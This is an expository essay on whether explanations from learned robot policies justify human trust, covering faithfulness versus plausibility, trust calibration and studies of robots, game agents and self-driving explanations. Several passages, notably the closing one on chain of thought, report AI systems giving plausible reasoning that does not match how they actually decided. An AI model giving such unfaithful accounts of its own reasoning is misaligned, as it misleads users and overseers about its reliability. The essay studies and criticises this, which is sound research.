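# Whether explanations that build trust in a robot's learned policy justify that trust

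## Learned robot policies, explanations and justified trust

A learned policy is a rule, acquired from data or by trial and error, that maps what a robot senses to what it does. Such policies drive cars, fold laundry and steer robot arms. Because no programmer wrote the rule, people cannot simply look up why the robot did what it did. Many developers therefore build robots that explain themselves, usually in words, hoping people will trust them more. But an explanation can raise trust without showing why the robot acted or whether it will act well next time, so the added trust may not be justified.

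Just before a self-driving car brakes at a crossing, the model controlling it might output the sentence "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down". Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They point out that the sentence implies both that the stated reason contributed to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian was a relevant cause of it. Both claims can be false even when the car drives correctly. It may have slowed because the vehicle ahead slowed, or because cars in its training data nearly always slow at painted crossings. A passenger couldn't tell the difference, but a car relying on those cues might not slow when the road ahead is empty and someone steps out where there is no crossing. Manalu and colleagues found that the text was only weakly tied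 to the driving in the four models they tested.

### How a robot acquires a policy

In symbols, a policy is a conditional distribution π(A | o), which gives the probability of each possible action A given an observation o. In the robots surveyed in *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), o usually combines camera images, an instruction in words and, for robot arms, the state of the joints. A is often a "chunk", a short run of future movements.

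Most such policies begin with imitation learning. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control, and the recording pairs each observation with the action the person took. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. *RL²-VLA* (2026) writes this objective as maximising the log-likelihood of the demonstrated action chunks. Kadam and Parsa report that one method learned fine two-handed skills from 50 demonstrations, while π0, a general-purpose model, trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data. The objective does not include the person's reasons for acting. If two cues always occur together in the recordings, a policy that responds to the wrong cue scores as well as a policy that responds to the right one.

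In reinforcement learning, the robot learns from a reward instead of recorded actions. It tries actions and receives a numerical score at each step, and training makes the actions that lead to a higher total more likely, usually with later rewards counting for less. Developers often apply it after imitation. One method in the survey combined demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections from experts, and roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest of its tasks (which included folding laundry and making espresso). But a reward, too, is usually based only on what happened, not on why it happened.

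A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters. Developers take a model already trained on images and text from the web and train it further to control a robot. This starting point matters for explanation because a network that began as a language model can also produce sentences. Some VLAs write out a plan, subtasks or a description of the scene before they move, and this text is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought.

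The cue a robot's policy relies on can be far from the one it appears to rely on. *LangForce* (2026) describes a VLA trained for tabletop tasks with the instructions hidden, so that it had only the images to go on. It succeeded 44.6% of the time over 24 simulated tasks, against 47.8% for the version that received instructions, because the scenes revealed the task. Success on these tasks is therefore poor evidence that a robot followed an instruction, even though anyone watching would naturally assume that it had. The result does not prove that the version given instructions ignored them.

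A developer can inspect every parameter of a learned policy, but the parameters are billions of unlabelled numbers. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with the network's internal activity. At each step, a layer produces long vectors of numbers, and no single coordinate has a meaning that a person could name, such as "the gripper is holding the bowl". This is because the network represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, which is called superposition. Each coordinate therefore mixes parts of many quantities, and each quantity is spread over several coordinates. Watching the robot does not reveal the cause of a failure either. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer cannot tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early.

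Ahmed and colleagues made some progress with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses those vectors as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They could name some of the features, and in one VLA, holding a single named feature at a high value made the arm move in the named way for twelve of fourteen kinds of motion. Features are harder to name in a VLA than in a chatbot, though. As *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) notes, researchers can name a language model's feature by the words it makes the model more likely to produce, but a VLA outputs movement instead of words.

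### What an explanation explains, and where it comes from

In the meantime people depend on explanations, which differ first in scope. A local explanation concerns one action, and a global one describes the policy as a whole. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) gives examples of both. Its local examples are saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a decision, and reward decomposition, which splits the reward an agent expects from an action into its components. Its global example is a strategy summary, which shows the agent's behaviour in selected situations so that the viewer can form a picture of how it generally acts. The sentence about the pedestrian is local, so even if it is entirely true, it does not explain how the policy responds to cyclists.

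Explanations also differ in origin. Some policies, such as the decision trees that *TREX* (2026) mentions, are simple enough to serve as their own explanation. For the large networks that run most learned robots, the usual choice is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the policy has chosen its action. A reasoning trace comes before the action. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines the difference only by timing, calling an explanation post-hoc if it comes after the event it explains and ante-hoc if it comes before.

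It is easy to check whether a policy wrote its reason before it moved, but that order does not show that the reason caused the movement. The policy may have computed the movement by a route that bypasses the text, in which case the reasoning trace is a rationalisation, a plausible reason that did not produce the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy reached its decision. A trace can be functional without being faithful, so better driving after a model learns to write traces does not show that the traces are true.

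*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) explains why a rationalisation is a weak basis for expectations. A rationalisation may fit every observed decision but hold only for similar cases, and in general the only way to find out where it fails is to test more cases. For example, "It slows for pedestrians" may fit a robot's behaviour at a thousand marked crossings but fail at the first unmarked one.

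### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between faithfulness and plausibility in explanations of language software, and the distinction applies equally to robots. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually caused the output or, for a robot, the action. Plausibility is the degree to which the explanation convinces the person who receives it. An explanation can have either property without the other. If a developer trains a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote and attaches it to a finished model, the generator learns to produce explanations that people find acceptable, but nothing ties them to the model's computation.

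Jacovi and Goldberg say that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with such an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, whereas a visibly bad explanation would have made the judge cautious.

Asking people how good an explanation looks therefore measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat a maker's description of a model as "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking.

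Better performance by the user does not establish that an explanation is faithful either, as their imaginary case shows. A system labels text and shows a heat map of the words that supposedly mattered. The map highlights random content words when the label is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the first kind of map more convincing, so they accept more of the correct labels and do better at their task, even though every map misrepresents how the model chose its label.

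They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation loses information because it is shorter than the process it describes, and a critic who tries hard enough can nearly always find an input where the explanation doesn't match the process. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

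The vocabulary of trust comes from older work on autopilots and industrial control. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the robot in charge or acting on its output. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, while a passenger with no other way home may ride in a car they distrust. A trust questionnaire and a count of interventions can therefore give different results for the same person.

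People can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the potential benefit. They call the match between a person's trust and the system's actual capabilities calibration. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them.

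In *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, Sanneman and Shah (2020) argue that designers of robots that explain themselves should aim to match people's trust to what the robot can do, which will sometimes mean lowering that trust. They build on Lee and See's three kinds of information that support trust: performance (what the automation achieves), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). A factory robot might state that it places 90% of items correctly, that it follows a fixed schedule, or that it can lift 10 kilograms but cannot sense a person in its workspace. The sentence about the pedestrian gives only process information, so a passenger who takes it as a sign of good performance may be mistaken.

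Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea. Those who trusted their chosen system more also tended to report that their trust matched its performance. The survey had no independent record of how well the systems performed, so it could not show whether their trust actually did, and Rehman states that perceived and actual calibration may differ.

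Calibration can be of little use if it holds only on average. Suppose a robot attempts 100 tasks and succeeds on 80. A supervisor who is 80% confident on every task is calibrated but can't tell which 20 will fail. She can leave the robot in charge and accept 20 failures, or do all the work herself. A second supervisor has learned to tell easy tasks from hard ones. He is 95% confident on 70 tasks and 45% confident on the other 30, and the robot succeeds at those rates. His average confidence is also 80%, but if he takes over the 30 hard tasks, he can expect only three or four failures among the 70 he leaves to the robot.

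The second supervisor's trust has resolution, Lee and See's term for how precisely trust distinguishes levels of capability. For a robot, this means in practice how well a person's trust separates the situations the robot handles from those it does not. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) makes the same point about accuracy figures. A supervisor who knows only that a system scored 99% in testing cannot tell whether the present case is the one in a hundred that it gets wrong, or whether it resembles the test cases at all. Sanneman and Shah describe a car with plenty of training data from highways and little from cities. A single level of trust in that car, even if it is accurate on average, will be too low on the highway and too high in the city.

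### Justified trust and the evidence test

A person can also trust a robot the right amount by luck. Someone who trusts a robot because it has a pleasant voice may happen to have a good robot. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, exclude this case by defining warranted trust as trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. They first require a "contract", a statement of what the person is trusting the system to do, since a car can be trustworthy for motorway driving and nothing else. Trust in that contract is warranted if a change in the system's ability to fulfil it would change the trust.

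This suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, secretly make the model worse or better, and measure their trust again. If their trust doesn't change, it was based on something other than the model's quality. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise distinguishes appropriate trust from warranted trust, and notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

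From here on, justified trust means trust based on evidence that would have been different had the robot been unreliable. In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) use the phrase for confidence in robots that meet people's expectations and communicate enough for people to understand them. That standard is looser, because a false explanation can make a person feel that they understand a robot. Mazzola and colleagues also warn that explanations from language models can be both convincing and misleading.

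The stricter definition can be expressed in probabilities. Suppose a buyer thinks a policy is 70% likely to be reliable, and the robot then gives a fluent, sensible explanation of something it did. If reliable and unreliable policies produce such explanations equally often, the buyer's estimate should stay at 70%.

Now suppose that 90% of reliable policies would produce the explanation and only 30% of unreliable ones. Of 100 policies like this one, 70 are reliable and 63 of those produce it; 30 are unreliable and 9 of those produce it. So 63 of the 72 policies that give the explanation are reliable, and the buyer's figure should rise to 87.5%:

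0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.63 / 0.72 = 0.875

The other 28 policies do not produce the explanation, and only 7 of them are reliable, so a buyer who looks for the explanation and does not find it should lower their confidence that the policy is reliable to 25%. The rise in confidence when the explanation is present is justified partly because confidence would fall if it were absent. Weighted by how often each occurs, the two figures average back to 70%. A style of explanation that raises trust in any robot it accompanies, reliable or not, is therefore not evidence of reliability.

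Jacovi, Miller and colleagues discuss trust based on a polished interface. Well-funded teams tend to build both polished interfaces and better models, so polish is more common among good systems and would seem to pass the test. Jacovi and colleagues still count this trust as unwarranted, because if someone damaged the model and left the interface alone, the user would trust the system just as much. The same standard applies to justified trust here, so the 90% and the 30% must describe what the same explanation method would output for the same robot, once with a good policy and once with a bad one. The 30% is harder to obtain because it requires a supply of bad policies to run the method on.

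The test does not specify what an explanation has to contain. The punctuation heat map is false about the model, but a user who notices the pattern still has evidence about whether the present label is correct. The evidence does not have to be an explanation, either. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues trace warranted trust to two sources, which they illustrate with trust in a doctor. Intrinsic trust arises when a person understands the system's true reasoning and finds that it matches their idea of good reasoning, as with a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from observed behaviour, as with a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses, and is warranted only to the extent that future cases resemble those already observed.

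Researchers and designers hold four views on what explanations are for. The first is that explanations should win people's trust, because a robot that people refuse to use helps no one. The second is that only a faithful explanation, one that reports the real cause of the robot's action, justifies trust. The third is that explanations should teach people to predict the policy, especially where it will fail. The fourth is that trust should rest on testing, which explanations can at most supplement. Supporters of these views disagree about whether raising trust is a success in itself, whether an explanation must be faithful, whether someone who can predict a robot also needs to know the cause of its actions, and whether explanations add anything to a good test record.

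## The view that explanations should win people's trust

Supporters of this view argue that a capable robot is of little use if the people around it distrust it enough to reject it, as the paper-mill operators rejected their controllers, or to watch it so closely that they might as well do its job themselves. Even a robot that people accept can take up their time at first. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, point out that people who meet an unfamiliar robot tend to test it and keep an eye on it instead of getting on with their own work. A sentence of explanation is useful if it shortens that period.

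People also expect reasons from those they work with. Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, cite research in which preschool children explained clocks, lions and clouds by what they are for. The researchers argue that people want explanations so strongly because explanations help them understand one another, and so trust one another and work together. On this view, a robot that never gives reasons for its actions is hard to work with, even if it moves well.

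In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) add that an explanation is communication and need not report the machine's actual computation. People often have no conscious access to the causes of their own behaviour, and when pressed for a reason they make up a plausible one. Listeners accept such reasons and still get some idea of the speaker's mind from them. An exact account of a robot's computation may be less useful to them. Many game-playing agents, for example, learn a Q-value for each possible action, which is an estimate of the total reward that will follow from it. "Left had the highest Q-value" correctly explains why the agent moved left, but it would not help most people.

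### The robot that opened medicine bottles

Edmonds and colleagues tested which kinds of explanation raise trust, using a two-armed robot that had learned to open medicine bottles with safety caps. The task is hard to explain because a video of someone opening a bottle does not show how hard they press, so the researchers recorded 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with 26 force sensors. Of these, 29 were on a bottle with no lock, 23 on a push-and-twist cap and 12 on a cap that opens only if pinched in the right places.

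They trained two components on these recordings. The symbolic planner is a grammar G, a set of probabilistic rules for the sequences of actions, such as grasping, pushing, twisting and pulling, that open a bottle. It gives p(aₜ₊₁ | a₀:ₜ, G), the probability of the next action given all the actions so far. The touch-based model uses only the latest action and the forces at the gripper, fₜ, to give p(aₜ₊₁ | aₜ, fₜ). The forces on a gripper differ from those on a hand, so this model first translates the robot's readings into what a person's hand would have felt, then predicts what the person would have done next. A combined system uses both components, choosing the action that maximises p(aₜ₊₁ | a₀:ₜ, fₜ, G).

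The robot made 31 attempts on each of five bottles, two of which were new to it. The combined system succeeded more often than the planner alone (χ²(1) = 10.09, p = 0.0015) or the touch model alone (χ²(1) = 13.01, p < 0.001). The two components did about equally well on their own (χ²(1) = 0.13, p = 0.72), though the touch model was better on the pinch cap.

To study trust, Edmonds and colleagues recruited 163 students and excluded 13 who failed a check that they understood the touch display. The other 150, in five groups, all watched the same two videos, one of the robot opening a bottle and one of it failing to. One group saw only the videos. Three groups also saw a live display beside the videos, showing the planner's steps, the forces on the gripper (as colours from green to red) or both. After each video, the last group read a short summary, written by the researchers, of why the robot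 had succeeded or failed. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted or believed that the robot had the ability to open a medicine bottle. Finally, they watched a new run with no explanation and predicted each next action from eight options.

The supplement to the paper gives the group means, with standard deviations for trust in brackets:

| Explanation | Trust rating | Next actions predicted correctly |
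|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 (16.8) | 48.1% |
| Planner display | 81.9 (17.4) | 64.1% |
| Touch display | 75.7 (16.2) | 54.1% |
| Both displays | 82.6 (17.5) | 64.4% |
| Text summary | 70.1 (22.7) | 59.3% |

Trust differed between the groups (F(4,145) = 2.85, p = 0.026). People who saw both displays or the planner display alone reported more trust than people with no explanation (t(58) = 2.42, p = 0.019 and t(58) = 2.27, p = 0.027) and more than readers of the text summary (p = 0.022 and p = 0.030). The touch display made no significant difference. Prediction also differed between groups (F(4,145) = 3.12, p = 0.017). This time readers of the text summary did better than people with no explanation (t(58) = 2.14, p = 0.036), and people who saw both displays (t(58) = 3.29, p = 0.002) or the planner display alone (t(58) = 2.99, p = 0.004) did too.

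Five groups allow ten pairwise comparisons on each measure, and Edmonds and colleagues report no correction for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by ten, giving 0.005. At that threshold, the gains in prediction from the planner display and from both displays together would be significant, but none of the differences in trust would be. The evidence for the paper's main result, that explanations raised trust, is therefore weaker than the evidence for its result about prediction.

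Edmonds and colleagues counted prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust because they presumed that people trust a robot more when they can predict it better. Their own results include evidence against this: the group given a text explanation predicted the robot better than the group given no explanation, but trusted it no more. A person may also correctly predict that a robot is about to fail, which is no reason to trust it more.

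Every group watched the same videos, so the eleven extra points of trust from the combined display cannot reflect any difference in the robot. The researchers suspect that a live plan gives people a sense that the robot is making rational decisions, while a stream of forces is too tedious to give that impression. Because the components that perform well may not be the ones that win trust, they recommend that robots include both. On the pinch cap, the component whose display won little trust was better at opening the bottle.

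### Reasons in a player's words

The displays in the bottle study came from the robot's own planner and sensors, but rationale generation doesn't draw on the agent's decision process. *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that explains an agent's moves "regardless of how the decisions are made". People play a game and say why they make each move, and a network learns to translate a description of the game and the move into the kind of sentence a player would have said. The network can then generate explanations for any agent that plays the same game.

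The game was Frogger, in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river of floating logs. In the 2017 work, Ehsan and colleagues collected 225 moves with comments from 12 players and wrote a grammar that produced similar sentences. The network produced the right kind of sentence for 69% to 80% of the situations held back from training, depending on the map, while always choosing the most common kind was right at most 20% of the time. A sentence counted as right if it matched what the grammar would produce for that situation, regardless of why an agent had moved.

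They then told 53 people to imagine that they were sheltering in a dome and relied on robots to fetch their food. Three robots moved identically, but one gave generated reasons, one announced its moves ("I will move right") and one displayed numbers. People were most satisfied with the robot that gave reasons, then with the one that announced its moves, and all the differences were significant. One participant said of the first robot, "He felt like a friend rather than a robot." Ehsan and colleagues then proposed adding increasing amounts of error to the reasons to find out how inaccurate they could become before people's confidence and rapport suffered.

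In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues replaced the artificial sentences with over 2,000 comments from 60 players. The game paused for ten seconds after each move while the player explained it. The researchers trained two versions of the network. One received only the 7 × 7 grid of squares around the frog and produced short reasons about the next step, while the other received the whole board and produced longer reasons that mentioned plans. For the same move to the right, the first version's reason was that there were cars to the left and in front, and the second's was that a more central position left more time to react to a car from either side.

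In the first of two studies, 128 people rated the reasons for five moves on how confident each reason made them in the character's ability, how human it seemed, whether it justified the move and whether it helped them understand the move. Generated reasons scored well above randomly picked players' comments on all four measures, but below the comments that three researchers had agreed were the best. In the second study, 65 people compared the two versions of the network. The whole-board version gave 48 of them more confidence in the agent's ability to do its task, while 15 chose the other version. Several explained that the agent seemed to think ahead.

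But human players made the moves in these studies, so no agent had thought ahead, and participants were rating the ability of an agent that had not played. Ehsan and colleagues also mention that a reinforcement learning agent learned to play Frogger well when it could observe only a limited window of the board. If a developer attached the whole-board network, which inspired more confidence, to that agent, the network could generate reasons involving cars and logs that the agent could not detect.

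The researchers acknowledge much of this. They state that rationales do not literally expose an agent's inner workings, that the method trades accuracy for speed, and that users may need other explanations too. They chose the word "rationale" partly because "rationalisation" suggests making excuses. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) modestly describes the first phase of the work as an "existence proof" that the method was technically feasible, and adds that people found the rationales satisfactory.

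Ehsan and colleagues also claim that rationales give some insight into why an agent acted, which is harder to defend. A rationale draws only on the situation, the move and what people say about such moves, whereas the introspective explanations that researchers have tried for self-driving cars draw on the controller's own processing. A rationale is therefore true of the agent only if the agent happened to move for the reasons a human player would have. The comparison with human rationalisation is weakest here. People resemble one another, so a reason someone makes up may still be a fair guide to what they will do next, but reinforcement learning, as Ehsan and colleagues had noted in 2017, does not learn to play Frogger as people do.

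Two members of the group later published a warning, *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021). It discusses a study with three robots that again behaved identically, one of which displayed unlabelled Q-values. Participants with a background in AI found this robot the hardest to understand but rated it as more intelligent, because they associated numbers with logical thinking. Participants without that background couldn't understand the numbers and took this as a sign of intelligence. The researchers had not expected the numbers to raise trust and had not intended to mislead anyone, whereas placebic explanations, which have the form of a reason but no relevant information, can be a deliberate trick. Ehsan and Riedl advise designers to make people reflect on an explanation instead of simply accepting it, for instance by asking them what the robot would have done in a different situation.

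### Leaving a robot alone, betting on it and following it

Ratings capture only the trust people state, and the practical case for winning trust concerns what people do. Rosenthal and Carter measured how willing people were to leave a robot alone. Sixty people played the video game Snake while a small robot drove across an illustrated map on the table beside them, and they had to press a button whenever it entered a certain kind of square, such as a comet on a map of space. Half of them also heard that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares. Each person supervised three runs on three maps, and the robot entered one of those squares early in one run, late in another and not at all in the third. More key presses in the game meant less attention to the robot.

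The explanation had no overall effect on play or on ratings of trust. But its effect on play varied by map, both for key presses (F = 3.16, p = 0.045) and for lost games (F = 4.37, p = 0.014). On the first two maps, people who had heard the explanation pressed more keys and lost fewer games, and by the third map the difference had gone. None of the comparisons on single maps was significant. Rosenthal and Carter conclude that an explanation can offset a robot's novelty. The evidence is weak, and the difference may have another cause. Only the people who had heard the explanation knew that entering a comet square was a mistake, so they may have expected to press the button less often.

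The explanation was also false. The robot followed a path set in advance without sensing where it was, and in two of the three runs that path went through the squares it was supposedly avoiding. If the explanation did make people more willing to look away, it gave them no good reason to. It did no measurable harm, since people who heard it reported the errors as quickly as everyone else. Trust ratings fell sharply after an error, whether or not people had heard the explanation.

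Explanations can also fail to win trust. Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022), in *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, showed 92 people clips of two simulated robots playing a complicated version of noughts and crosses, and asked them to bet on the winner. Both robots ran the same learned policy. In two of the three groups, one robot also gave a reason for each move, which 12 hand-written rules generated after the policy had chosen the move. People in those groups found the explaining robot more lifelike and more human-like, but no more competent or intelligent, and placed 90 of their 183 bets on it. In the third group, neither robot explained anything, yet people preferred the red robot to the blue one by 57 bets to 36, perhaps because of its colour or voice.

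Ambsdorf and colleagues suggest that their explanations may not have been precise or convincing enough. The even split between the two robots is disappointing if explanations are supposed to win trust. But the robots were equally good, so the explanations gave nobody grounds for preferring one to the other. More persuasive explanations would only have created a preference that the robots' abilities did not support.

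The stakes are higher when a person physically follows the robot. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested a four-legged robot guide dog in a hallway with 12 people, two of them blind or visually impaired and ten sighted and wearing eye masks. Every two or three seconds, a language model turned a list of detected obstacles into a spoken comment of at most eight words. In two of the three conditions, the model also received the planned route. After each of six walks, participants rated their trust in the robot and their satisfaction with its explanations.

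Ratings of satisfaction and trust were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.949), and Young and colleagues take this to suggest that better explanations are critical for increasing trust. The correlation is weak support for that because the same people filled in both questionnaires after the same walk, and some of the trust items concerned how well the robot communicated. A pleasant walk or a habit of giving high marks would also raise both scores. Comparing the conditions is more informative because the researchers varied the explanations between them. People were more satisfied with comments on obstacles and route every three seconds than with a version that added a longer history of obstacles and spoke every two seconds (3.74 against 3.26 out of 5, corrected p = 0.038). Their trust ratings were also higher (3.81 against 3.49), but that difference was not significant after correction (p =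 0.063).

Both participants who were blind or visually impaired said that the robot's definite way of speaking made them trust it. One said "it wasn't guessing". But the eight-word limit on comments left little room to express doubt, so the tone did not indicate how certain the system was. The object detector could not recognise walls or support beams, and some participants had minor collisions with them. Some comments announced turns that did not exist. In the condition without route data, one sample comment ended "Continue forward safely", although the language model had no information about where the robot was going.

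More encouragingly, participants reported that their trust grew when the robot announced a movement and then carried it out. This trust came from comparing the explanation with what happened next, which people can do only when the explanation contains a checkable claim. A robot whose movements did not match its announcements would have failed this check, and one participant who noticed such a mismatch was less satisfied with the comments.

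### Earned and unearned trust

For AI in general, more explanation goes with slightly more trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2, so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. In an experiment with 128 people, Truss and Schmitt (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, added text from a language model to charts that explained other models' decisions. Trust rose by 0.26 points on a five-point scale, and the benefit was largest for people who had seen the fewest explanations of this kind.

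The main objection to counting such gains as successes is that none of these measures separates earned from unearned trust. The robot studies varied the explanation while keeping the robot's abilities the same. This is the right way to find out whether an explanation raises trust, but it also means that any rise is not a response to a better robot. To test whether trust is justified, researchers would instead need to keep the method of explanation the same, make the policy worse, and see whether trust falls. Some evidence from outside robotics suggests that it might not. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites studies of language models in which explanations made people rely more on correct and incorrect answers alike. Seeming trustworthy also does not guarantee that a robot explains itself well. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) reports that people see robots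 that reason about human beliefs as more trustworthy, but that robots' explanations may fail to improve understanding or decisions.

The best reply is that too little trust is also miscalibration. If people underrate a good robot, an explanation that raises their trust makes it more accurate, even if the explanation isn't evidence that the robot is good. The bottle study can illustrate this if we treat its ratings as the success rates people expected, in percent. People who saw no explanation rated the robot 71.7, and people who saw both displays rated it 82.6. If the robot really opened 85% of bottles, the displays would reduce the error from 13.3 points to 2.4. If it opened 60%, they would increase the error from 11.7 points to 22.6. Edmonds and colleagues did not compare the ratings with the robot's success rate, so their results don't show whether the displays made people's trust more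 accurate.

The reply therefore works only when someone already knows that people trust the robot too little, which they can learn only from a record of how the robot performs. Even then, a general rise in trust would not help anyone predict which bottles the robot will fail to open.

Part of the field has long aimed instead for trust that fits the system. The American defence research agency DARPA, whose programme on explainable AI ran from 2017 to 2021, wanted users to "appropriately trust" AI systems, which sometimes means trusting them less. Atf and Lewis borrow a distinction between trust enforcement, which presents selected information so that people will trust a system, and trust empowerment, which gives them all the relevant information and lets them decide. Someone who wants explanations to win trust can accept trust empowerment, but must then also accept explanations that reduce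 trust. A developer who judges explanations only by how much trust they win has no reason to mention the caps that the robot can't handle.

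## The view that only a faithful explanation justifies trust

On this view, an explanation can justify trust only if it reports what actually produced the robot's action. The argument has four steps:

1. Trust is an expectation about situations that will differ from those the robot has already met. Which differences matter depends on what drives the robot's behaviour, so justified trust needs evidence about what drives it.
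2. A rationalisation would sound the same whatever drove the behaviour.
3. Words that would be the same either way are not evidence.
4. So a rationalisation cannot justify trust, and an explanation that does justify it must be faithful.

For example, one car may brake in response to pedestrians and another in response to painted crossings. A text generator that receives only the scene and the fact that the car braked will write the same sentence about both.

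The rival views reject different parts of this argument. People who want explanations to win trust think an explanation doesn't have to be evidence, as long as it corrects distrust of a good robot. People who want explanations to teach prediction think nobody needs to know the cause of the robot's behavior, as long as they can foresee what it will do and where it will fail. People who prefer testing also think knowing the cause is unnecessary, since a thousand safe stops by a car are evidence about the next stop even if nobody knows why the car stopped.

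Jacovi, Miller and colleagues partly agree with the last group, since they count trust based on past behaviour as warranted. The claim that only a faithful explanation justifies trust is too strong if it excludes all other evidence. It is easier to defend if it means only that, among explanations, faithful ones can justify trust and rationalisations cannot. Its supporters can add that a test record applies only to cases like those tested, and that knowing what causes the robot's behaviour helps people judge which cases are alike.

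### Sentences tied to a car's controller

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, built introspective explanations and rationalisations for the same driving network. They call an explanation introspective if it draws on the system's internal state, and a rationalisation if it justifies the behaviour afterwards. They write that explanations should help people accept the car, anticipate what it will do and communicate with it. They argue that rationalisations can help with acceptance but are less useful for anticipation and communication.

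Kim and colleagues' controller divides each camera image into a 12 × 20 grid and gives every square an attention weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It uses the weighted squares to set the car's acceleration and change of course. A second network, which has three versions, writes a sentence about what the car is doing and why. The strongly aligned version uses the controller's attention weights. The weakly aligned version has its own, but training penalises it for departing from the controller's. The rationalising version has its own weights and no such penalty. All three versions receive the controller's chosen acceleration and change of course.

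In one clip, the controller attended to the vehicle ahead. The introspective versions produced explanations such as "because the car in front is moving slowly", while the rationalising version, which had not attended to that vehicle, wrote that the car was turning right. Yet three judges rated the versions almost equally. Across 250 clips, a majority of the judges accepted 165 explanations from the weakly aligned version, 160 from the rationalising version and 156 from the strongly aligned one. The judges rated plausibility, not faithfulness, but the results suggest that passengers could not identify a rationalisation by how plausible it sounds.

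Alignment does not guarantee faithfulness either. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the controller can attend to a region that has no effect on the driving. Researchers can filter such regions out, but they left that for later work. The wording of an explanation can also be unfaithful, because the training sentences came from people who watched videos of human drivers and imagined they were driving instructors. If the controller attends to a square containing a painted crossing and a pedestrian, the second network will probably mention the pedestrian, because an instructor would. The shared attention weights do not show whether the controller was responding to the pedestrian or the crossing.

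### Text written before the action

Kim and colleagues' sentences came after the controller's decision, but a reasoning trace comes before the action, so it is more tempting to treat the trace as the cause. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against this in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and found that 217 had methods or safety arguments that would fail if the chain of thought did not reflect the model's real computation. These included 14 of the 37 papers on autonomous systems.

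In the first version of the paper, from 2025, Barez and colleagues set several conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the stated steps rather than on some unstated influence. The text must disclose all the relevant causes, though it need not list every internal computation. The reasoning must also be sound. The 2026 revision no longer strictly requires soundness, because a model can reason badly and its chain of thought can still report that reasoning accurately.

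Barez and colleagues draw their evidence from language models. In one experiment they cite, researchers slipped an answer into the question, and one model from early 2025 acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and another about 39%. In another experiment, a model added 36 and 59 partly by using stored patterns for sums of roughly that size, but when asked how, it described carrying digits as taught in school. Barez and colleagues suggest that such mismatches are hard to avoid because a written explanation has to present one step at a time, while a network runs many computations in parallel.

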